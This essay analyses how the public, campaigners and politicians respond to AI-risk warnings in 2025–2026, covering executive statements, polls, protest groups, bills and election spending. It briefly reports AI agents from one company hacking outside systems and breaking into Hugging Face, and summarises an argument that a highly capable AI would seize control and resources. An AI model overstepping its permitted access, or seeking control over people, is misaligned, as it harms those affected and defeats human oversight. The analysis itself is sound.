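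The inference fails if the warning is good for business, which it could be. An executive who tells investors that his product may one day outwit humanity is also telling them that it is extraordinarily powerful. Quartz read the January essay partly as "a positioning statement". In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the reactions to the September essay, although he chose to take Amodei at his word.

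Other critics think the companies want rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Yann LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of this in October 2023, and Sacks accused Anthropic of it two years later. After the September essay, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, complained of "regulatory monopolies" meant to hold China back. These accusers had interests of their own, so anyone who dismisses Amodei because of his interests should discount them for the same reason. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving its models away and would have suffered from limits on doing so. Sacks is a technology investor in an administration that wanted fewer rules, and Chinese companies compete with the companies being accused.

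Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and concludes that its chief executive is the wrong person to set the pace. I find this more persuasive than the charge of insincerity, because even a sincere executive can misjudge which precautions are enough when his company's value depends on the answer.

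Psychologists have tested how a speaker's self-interest affects persuasion, though not on the subject of AI. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave people arguments about the power of the courts from either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal was persuasive when he argued for stronger courts but not when he argued for weaker ones. In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken found that a speech against industrial pollution changed more minds when listeners expected the speaker to side with business.

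Neither experiment involved someone selling the thing he warned about. Stronger courts were clearly bad for a criminal, whereas people disagree about whether talk of extinction is bad for Anthropic. In a useful test, researchers would show randomly assigned groups the same warning, attributed to a chief executive, a professor or an employee who had resigned. They would also tell half of those who read the executive's version that his company was about to sell shares.

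### Pauses, launches and lobbying

If the warnings are mainly advertising, the companies are likely to issue them without giving anything up. If they are meant to shut out rivals, the companies are likely to ask for rules that large firms can easily afford and resist rules that expose them to new costs. Executives who mean what they say are likely to accept losses that their competitors don't share, and to keep the same position when it becomes expensive.

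Anthropic's delay has set the company back. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. He also said that no safety incident had caused the delay. But OpenAI had delayed work too, so Anthropic lost less ground to it, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research at Anthropic continued. The company has moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. Its shares rose by over 10% on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors didn't expect the delay to hurt, because the shares had fallen the week before and Reuters had reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption.

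OpenAI's pauses in the summer are weaker evidence of sincerity, because its agents had just attacked other businesses and it also had lawsuits and regulators to worry about. Altman has also said that OpenAI will postpone selling shares until it can "make confident safety decisions". The delay could be costly, but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

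Both companies kept launching products. OpenAI presented a range of more independent AI tools on the day of the White House accord. Anthropic released a flagship model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Reuters reported. Amodei had asked for slower progress, not a halt, so the launch didn't contradict him, but it does show how little the essay restricted his company at first. In February 2026, Anthropic had also dropped an earlier promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor.

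Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company only sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing. He also objects to its basic strategy of staying near the front and setting an example that others feel pressure to copy. This strategy pushes competitors to build faster as well as more safely, and Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

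The companies' lobbying records differ. Altman asked one Senate committee for licensing in 2023, but in May 2025 he told another that requiring government approval before companies release AI models would be disastrous. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California bill that Hinton and Bengio endorsed. Musk supported it, and Anthropic said after winning amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

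Anthropic has since asked for stricter rules. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, argues that Congress should not override state safety laws unless it passes a federal law at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposes. Amodei's November essay adds that obeying a new AI law shouldn't protect companies from being sued. A company that wanted regulation mainly as a shield would probably ask for protection from both state laws and lawsuits, so these positions are evidence against the cynical reading.

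Some of the policies Amodei asks for would profit Anthropic, though he also has security reasons for them, since he fears both authoritarian governments and misuse by criminals. He backs three bills to tighten export controls on advanced chips, which would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. In July 2026 Anthropic did not sign a letter from other companies supporting open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. It published its own position instead, in which Amodei called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, the practice of training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. The programmer Simon Willison, who compared the two letters, also quotes him as saying that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weights models. Anthropic can also afford auditors and risk assessments more easily than a start-up can, which would give it an advantage if the law required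 them.

On this evidence, advertising alone poorly explains Amodei's actions since September, because he has accepted some burdens and asked for laws that would impose more. That doesn't show that the rules he prefers are the right ones. Altman's changes of position on licensing are harder to explain by conviction alone. Musk founded an AI company in the same month he signed a call for a pause, which could mean that he was insincere or that he trusted nobody else to build AI.

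### Trust in the companies and their heads

Americans mostly agree with the warnings but distrust the people who give them. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, eight days after Amodei's first essay. Of those polled, 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, 55% thought a slowdown would be good, and 13% thought it would be bad. But 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

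In a Quinnipiac University poll taken after the White House accord, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 77% wanted companies either to slow down or to pause while the safety of powerful systems was assessed. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian report in Arabic, includes these results.

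Two other surveys asked about individuals. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports a survey of 1,566 registered voters in early May. Veleonis is an advisory firm that sells help with public opinion, so it has a reason to emphasise bad ratings. CNBC and Generation Lab surveyed 1,088 people aged 18 to 34 and published the results in August. Their survey asked "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?", according to Wilkins (2026) in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately That It’s Almost Hard to*. The figure for Amodei comes from Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names*.

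| Executive | Positive minus negative views, registered voters, May 2026 | Don't trust him on AI, ages 18 to 34, August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | −3 | 65% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | −33 | about 76% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | −51 | 69% |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | −66 | 71% |

Amodei does better than Altman among voters but worse among young people. The answer options in the second survey may explain some of the difference. Respondents apparently couldn't answer "don't know", since Nadella's 35% trust and 65% distrust add up to 100%. Those who had never heard of Amodei had to choose, and it is easy to distrust a stranger who runs an AI company. Nadella, who does best in both surveys, runs a company that most people know for office software. The surveys give no sign that warning the public has made Amodei popular.

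As with warnings from AI scientists, people who think AI companies are reckless already partly agree with an executive's warning. Distrust matters more when the executive goes on to say which safeguards would be enough. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted independent safety standards for AI companies. In the May survey, only 10% of voters named Google, the most popular choice, as the company they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, and most named no company or weren't sure.

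The incidents of 2026 made the warnings more believable, but they also made it harder to trust the people giving them to keep AI safe. Altman had to explain an attack by his own company's agents. On 29 September, while he was on stage presenting new products, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Amodei's main example was a competitor's failure, which could have looked like an attack on that company. He avoided this by telling every company to act as if the incident had been its own and by acknowledging that Anthropic had had similar, less severe ones.

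Polls can't yet show how much any of this changed opinion of the two men. The May and August surveys came before and after the Hugging Face break-in, but they had different questions and respondents. Reuters/Ipsos repeated one question, on whether AI is having a negative effect on society. The share who thought so rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but a three-point change could be chance with samples of about this size.

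Amodei doubts that he can talk the public out of its dislike of AI. In a post in August, he called that dislike "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that went back decades, and said no publicity campaign would fix it. He thought "actually curing cancer" was one of the few things that might.

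## Writers, protesters and youth groups campaigning on AI risk

Amodei wants AI companies to slow down, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, want governments to stop them. MIRI's circle long regarded persuading the general public as a distraction, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that if somebody built too powerful an AI under present conditions, he expected everyone on Earth to die soon afterwards.

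He and Soares set out their reasoning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Whichever goals it ended up with, a system far more capable than people would seek control for the reason Hinton gives, and would take over the resources people need to live, leaving nobody alive to correct the mistake. LeCun's objection to Hinton applies here too, and some researchers who fear such a system think the book's title overstates how certain this outcome is.

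The book became a bestseller, and Soares toured with it. In February 2026 the two met Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices, and in March Soares spoke at a street protest. They want an international treaty against superintelligence. In May 2026 MIRI proposed a draft modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026), a Greek report that draws on Agence France-Presse.

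### Four campaign groups

PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and has branches in several countries. It wants an international halt to training the most powerful AI systems until developers can make them safe. Members march and write to legislators, and the group forbids them to break the law. Maxime Fournes is its chief executive, and Holly Elmore leads the American branch.

Stop AI came out of PauseAI. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) describes how Guido Reichstadter met Sam Kirchner through PauseAI and found that both wanted to use civil resistance. They helped found Stop AI, which demands a permanent ban on superintelligence. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. In September 2025 Reichstadter, then 45, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic, living on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker, followed with his own hunger strike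 outside Google DeepMind in London. Neither company responded. Trazzi later founded another protest group, Stop the AI Race.

Sneha Revanur started Encode in California in 2020, when she was 15, to oppose a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments, often made by algorithms. Encode now lobbies for laws against both present harms and catastrophes. It had roughly a thousand young volunteers in its early years, but professional staff who help write bills now do much of its work.

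ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti runs from London, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence while other AI development continues. Miotti argued in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, an article for the British radio station LBC, that merely slowing down, as Amodei proposes, would do nothing about the danger. His staff brief legislators, ask them to sign a statement on extinction risk, and draft laws for them.

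### Turnout compared with the school strikes

None of these groups has a reliable public membership count for late 2026, so turnout is the best available measure of their size. The London figures below come from Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. The San Francisco figures come from Transformer, Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026), KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) and Zougla.

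| Protest in 2026 | Reported turnout |
| --- | --- |
| London, February | More than 300 |
| San Francisco, a Saturday in March | Between a few dozen and 200 |
| San Francisco, Thursday 17 September | About 24 |
| San Francisco, Tuesday 20 October | About 24 |
| San Francisco, Saturday 14 November | About 150 |
| London, a weekend in November | Hundreds |

The German school strikes grew from almost nothing to about 300,000 marchers in the seven months after Thunberg first sat down outside the Swedish parliament. That total, which combines marches across Germany, is about a thousand times the size of the February march in London. More than three years after PauseAI began, the AI protests show no clear growth. November's crowd in San Francisco was larger than those in September and October, but it gathered on a Saturday, when most people are free.

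Elmore has said her protests are small because people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", Transformer reported. The school strikers could also recruit more easily, because pupils see each other every day and one of them can persuade a whole class to miss Friday's lessons. PauseAI has to find adults who mostly don't know one another.

AI protesters seem to be older than the school strikers, though the evidence is anecdotal. The three London marchers who gave their ages to reporters in November were 24, 33 and 60. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) describes some younger activists, 13 students who occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026.

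The closest thing to a school strike was the walkout on 20 October, which organisers said would reach about 50 American cities and campuses. Irreplaceable, a group launched in August by climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unions, organised it. The group demanded protection from catastrophe, a public share in AI profits and a freeze on AI development until the public has a say.

Those demands were no longer clear by the time they reached the public. FOX 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* presented the event as a protest about data centres. WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* reported that students talked about surveillance and about software rejecting their job applications. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reported concerns including cheating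 in exams, the environment and jobs for programmers. Thunberg left the choice of policies to others, but every striker could repeat her demand that governments listen to the scientists and cut emissions. A newcomer to AI has to work out whether the campaigners want a pause, a permanent ban, a ban on superintelligence alone or fewer data centres.

### Why no young campaigner is as famous as Thunberg

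Politico called Revanur the "Greta Thunberg of AI" in 2023, but few people outside AI policy know her name. Any explanation is conjecture, because nobody can test whether a different young campaigner would have become better known over the same years.

The absence of a famous young AI campaigner after about three years may simply mean that it is too early. Severn Cullis-Suzuki was 12 when she addressed the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Her speech moved many people, but no mass strike followed, and it was another 26 years before Thunberg emerged in the climate movement.

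A teenager may also have less moral authority on AI risk than on climate. Thunberg could tell older people that they would be dead before the worst of the warming arrived. Yudkowsky and Hinton warn of a disaster that could kill old and young together within years, so a child has no special right to complain. Job losses would be a better subject for a young speaker, because graduates fear that AI will do the entry-level work they would have started on.

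Thunberg could also point politicians to a scientific consensus. A young campaigner who told Congress to listen to the AI scientists would soon hear that LeCun and Hinton disagree about the risk. Reporters who want a dramatic warning can already get one from someone from the industry, such as Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that AI could kill everyone.

How Encode works may also matter. An organisation that negotiates the wording of bills needs lawyers and patience more than a celebrity, and its founder has less reason to say things that offend legislators.

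### The message test of October 2025

Many campaigners suspect that leading with extinction is a mistake. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested this on 1,063 American adults in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages in each.

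This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages, so each of the 18 messages came up about three times per person and roughly 3,500 times overall. A message that people chose as best and as worst equally often scored about zero.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also did well, and their scores varied least, so the exact wording mattered less. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most groups. They came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the test is not evidence that young people are especially unreceptive to them.

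The test by Trippenbach and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", because it only ranks messages against one another. One theme had to come last even if respondents found all six alarming. The researchers were looking for messages that would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they didn't measure whether anybody did either. Each theme had three messages, so one bad line could lower a theme's score a lot. Mental health would have scored about zero without an odd sentence about AI as a therapist. The test also took place nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident that may have made loss of control seem less abstract.

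In focus groups, people worried about their work but rarely connected the worry with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Children may therefore be a more useful campaign theme than jobs, even though jobs scored higher.

The researchers offer three reasons why extinction did poorly: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The first reason is hard to reconcile with the nuclear freeze movement, whose 1982 rally in New York drew about a million people, as Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* reminds its supporters. Trippenbach's team discuss a similar case, the 1983 nuclear war film *The Day After*, and answer that people already knew what had happened to Hiroshima. That answer is fair, but it implies that the main obstacle for AI campaigners is the lack of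 a familiar example, and that people will face the thought of mass death once they have one.

### Whether to lead with extinction

The test implies that the claim Yudkowsky and Soares are famous for is among the least likely to get people to protest. John Sherman, a former television producer who campaigns on extinction risk, told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He would start with people who are worried about their children or a nearby data centre.

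Soares disagrees. In his 2025 post *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he advised people to say plainly what they believe, because listeners notice when a speaker seems embarrassed by his own warning. Miotti's demand for a ban is another reason to talk about extinction directly. Fear of unemployment is a reason for retraining schemes or taxes on AI companies, but a poor reason to prohibit superintelligence everywhere. A government could meet every demand of a crowd protesting about jobs without reducing the danger of extinction. Some spokespeople also can't switch to talking mainly about jobs. Yudkowsky's views are in the title of his book, so reporters would ask why he had changed the subject.

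More than 100 British politicians have signed ControlAI's statement on extinction risk, which is some evidence that plain speaking works on them. This is consistent with the message test, because a legislator in a briefing can ask questions for half an hour, while a respondent in the test saw one sentence next to three others. Campaigns that need votes in parliament may have to open with a different subject from those that need a crowd.

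The October walkout combined the two approaches. In one appeal, Irreplaceable quoted AI researchers who think AI might kill everyone and also accused the companies of destroying jobs and wrecking the climate. The walkout drew no more people to OpenAI's offices than the September rally against the AI race drew elsewhere in the city. Both took place on working days in the same city, so the comparison is very weak evidence against the concrete approach.

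### A missing activist and a firebomb

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat allegedly made by Kirchner, a 27-year-old member of Stop AI. According to Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, he had told a friend it was too late for nonviolence and then disappeared. His friends warned the police that OpenAI's staff might be in danger. He was still missing in July 2026.

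Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. The case added to a general suspicion of protest. Transformer's report on the lockdown went straight on to discuss the pitfalls of building an activist movement, and the *Journal* later grouped Kirchner with a gunman who had fired 13 shots at an Indianapolis politician's house and left a note about data centres. The clearest example of an AI company blaming its critics came after a different incident.

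On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. His lawyer says he was in a severe mental health crisis. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, argued that irresponsible criticism of AI has real consequences, according to The News International's *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn*. PauseAI replied that the man had never been a member, and Fournes said the group exists to give people "a peaceful, democratic path". Some technical staff also disagreed with Lehane in public, and one objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers".

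Lehane had a point, because the suspect had written about extinction and reportedly carried a list of AI executives' home addresses. But a rule against frightening people would also silence Altman, who signed a statement comparing the danger from AI to nuclear war. Transformer defends the campaigners more convincingly by noting that decades of dire climate warnings did not lead to a wave of attacks on oil executives. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because AI campaigners accuse a handful of men well known within the movement.

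Organisations have learned to cut ties quickly. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted his words. Disowning someone doesn't entirely remove the association. The suspect in the Altman case had no formal tie to PauseAI, but reports still mentioned the group.

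Confrontation can also help a cause. Insulate Britain infuriated drivers by blocking roads, but Social Change Lab credits it with drawing attention to home insulation, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. Stop AI's early tactics were similar. But it is hard to see how moderate campaigners could gain from a threat against a company's employees.

### Bills, signatures and votes

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026, and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) confirms that ControlAI drafted it. The bill would ban any AI system that could seriously damage Britain's security by disabling or getting round the authorities, and would restrict the resources needed to build one.

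A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Roughly one in twenty of the two houses' 1,400 or so members signed. Private members' bills rarely become law without government help. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said this one was unlikely to get much further than its second reading, which Parliament had scheduled for 13 November.

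On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point", and said controlling it would be the main aim of Britain's year leading the G20 (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). ControlAI may have helped make such language normal in Parliament. But Burnham cited the government's own AI Security Institute, and he still wasn't proposing a ban.

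Several groups could claim some influence on the American bill to ban superintelligence, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Yudkowsky and Soares had met Sanders seven months earlier, and ControlAI had been circulating its own draft in Congress. Sanders's bill goes further than ControlAI's draft. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had staff and safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill went to committee in both chambers. The break-in at Hugging Face had also happened two months before the bill was introduced, so the timing alone is weak evidence of who persuaded whom.

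PauseAI's best-known success with legislators is a letter that 60 British parliamentarians signed in August 2025, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a promise about safety testing. The letter did not change any law, and Stop AI's campaigning has not led to a bill.

Of these groups, Encode has the most concrete results. It co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed, and SB 53, the weaker law that followed in 2025. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that proposes a bill or helps to write and promote it, so sponsorship is better evidence of involvement than a signature on a letter. But state senator Scott Wiener wrote and steered both bills, other groups also sponsored them, and SB 53 doesn't stop anyone from building superintelligence.

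## Politicians and party divisions over AI risk

Encode's bills went through California's legislature, where Democrats have large majorities. Most federal laws need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so one on AI will almost certainly need Republican votes. Republicans will be harder to win over if AI risk becomes a Democratic cause, as climate change did.

### What each party's voters think

Republicans used to be the more worried party. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the share who were more concerned than excited:

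| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Republicans minus Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | +14 |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | +14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | +13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | +9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | −1 |
| 2026 (June) | 49% | 56% | −7 |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI rose 10 points among Democrats and fell 10 points among Republicans. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly changed. Nearly all of the Republican decline had happened by June 2025, when *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) found the parties level.

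This is the best series available, but it measures unease about AI in general, so someone who dislikes chatbots and someone who fears extinction can give the same answer. An October 2026 poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* asked about extinction directly, and 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of it, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A year earlier, Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reported that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. The two polls can't establish a trend, even though the partisan gap is more than twice as wide in the later one, because "high risk of extinction" is a much stronger claim than "threaten".

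Majorities in both parties support regulating AI. The table below draws on Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026). Navigator is a progressive polling project, and the AJC poll covers only likely voters in Georgia. The question about speed is from an AP-NORC poll in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

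| View, 2026 | Source and date | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 80% | 58% |
| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research, October | 74% | 61% |
| The government should do more, rather than companies regulating themselves | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October | 82% | 61% |
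| AI is developing too fast | Los Angeles Times, September | about 75% | about 50% |

The Annenberg survey is especially useful because it interviewed mostly the same people twice, four months apart. The share who thought the government had done too little rose by 3 points among Democrats and 5 among Republicans, changes small enough to be due to chance. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, and the overall rise was far too large to be due to chance. So Democrats and Republicans moved in the same direction on the part of AI policy that voters were hearing most about.

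Views of Donald Trump probably explain some of the gap on regulation. Anderson and Bishop reported that in 2025, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. A Democrat who says the government has done too little may be judging the president as much as the policy, and some of these answers could reverse under a Democratic president.

The parties differ more over whether to work with other countries. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public interest first, but 6 in 10 Democrats wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries and 6 in 10 Republicans wanted the United States to act alone. In *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, Goddard (2026) cites a September poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on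 whether to slow down if that meant falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep a lead over China. This is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, whose main demand is a treaty.

Comparable polling by party is scarce outside the United States. In Britain, politicians don't divide neatly by party. Signatories of ControlAI's statement on extinction include Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister. In Germany, the closest research concerns what AI systems should be allowed to say. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes the regulation of online content as less politicised there than in the United States, though its researchers expected Green voters to be the most in favour of moderation. Neither case shows what voters think about losing control of AI.

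### Sanders, Hawley, Bannon and the Pope

Bernie Sanders presents AI as a story about billionaires. Transformer argues that he was the first senator to meet Yudkowsky and Soares because his politics had always been about holding the very rich to account. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, is more cautious. He vetoed SB 1047 and signed the weaker law that replaced it, and his state depends heavily on taxes from the technology industry.

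On the right, Josh Hawley talks more about workers and children than about extinction. But in 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced AI for federal testing, including tests for loss of control. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, campaigned on his podcast against a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. Three months later, Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed the statement against building superintelligence.

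Within days of his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and that AI was another such upheaval. The same month, two evangelical pastors, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to Trump urging him not to let companies build machines that nobody could control. Moore had advised Trump on religion, so he was a better messenger to Republican evangelicals than any pope. Leo is the first pope from the United States, but conservative Catholics lowered their opinion of Pope Francis over climate change, and they could do the same with Leo if he criticises a Republican president's policy.

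Trump is the most powerful politician on the other side. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH, and Axios reported in September 2026 that he considered a strong, smart president the only guardrail AI needed. Later that month he signed the voluntary accord with six technology executives. He had already made Anthropic a partisan name in February 2026 by calling it a radical-left company during a dispute over military use of its AI. In October 2025 his AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused the company of fear-mongering in response to an essay by Jack Clark, one of its founders.

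Attacks like these could lead Republican voters to see AI safety as a left-wing cause, although many on the left don't see it as theirs. Much of the field grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A former Biden official quoted by Transformer said people in Silicon Valley think effective altruists are politically close to the progressive senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil".

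### Campaign money in the November elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in 2026. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Public First, which Anthropic and Dario Amodei help fund, supports candidates who want stricter rules. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation that would override state laws.

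| | Public First | Leading the Future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending | more than $63 million | at least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41 |

These figures, from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, overstate Leading the Future's success because many of its candidates ran in safe seats. Neither network spent much on close contests. Sledge (2026) tracked the spending for the Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. His main finding, as relayed by the newsletter HR NEWS (2026) in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, was that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries by late October, while only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

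The best-known primary was in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Despite this larger sum, he lost in June. But his defeat mobilised supporters of AI safety, and after protests from OpenAI's staff, Brockman dropped plans to give a further $25 million.

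In November Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, partly credits anger over data centres. The industry's most embarrassing loss was in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent between $4 million and $5 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, and she lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning. Her figures combine the two industries, and crypto spent much more than AI.

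Brad Carson of Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". I doubt the results support this. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, but it was a terrible year for all Republicans. The fairest comparison is with Republicans who took the opposite side on AI, and UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that several backed by Public First also lost. If Republicans on both sides of the AI question did badly, AI was probably not the main reason. AI groups' spending was also small compared with the $445 million that Elon Musk spent on the election.

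Exit polls suggest that voters cared about AI, but they don't show how much. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites one in which 56% called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision. People readily say an issue matters when a pollster names it, and HR NEWS notes that AI still ranked low when voters compared it with other issues. The question also combined AI with data centres, so it doesn't separate voters worried about extinction from those worried about electricity bills.

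The election made the supporters of AI regulation in Congress more Democratic. New members include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI bills, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. But Public First helped re-elect Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has a bill on nuclear risks from AI. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's Republican governor-elect, but he later came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

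### Whether the coverage looks like climate coverage

Merkley and Stecula found that Republicans got a clear signal on climate from Democrats and a mixed one from their own side. If AI is following the same pattern, we would expect reporters to be quoting politicians in place of scientists, Democrats to mostly agree with one another, and conservative outlets to be presenting a Democrat their audience dislikes as the face of the issue.

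Current coverage fits part of that pattern. Until 2026, the best-known people warning about AI were scientists and executives. Politicians joined them during that year's election, and the Democrats among them now sound alike. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes candidates across the country running against the technology industry, and Senator Ed Markey promising its executives a forest's worth of subpoenas. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said in his victory speech that tech titans were building bunkers while warning of extinction.

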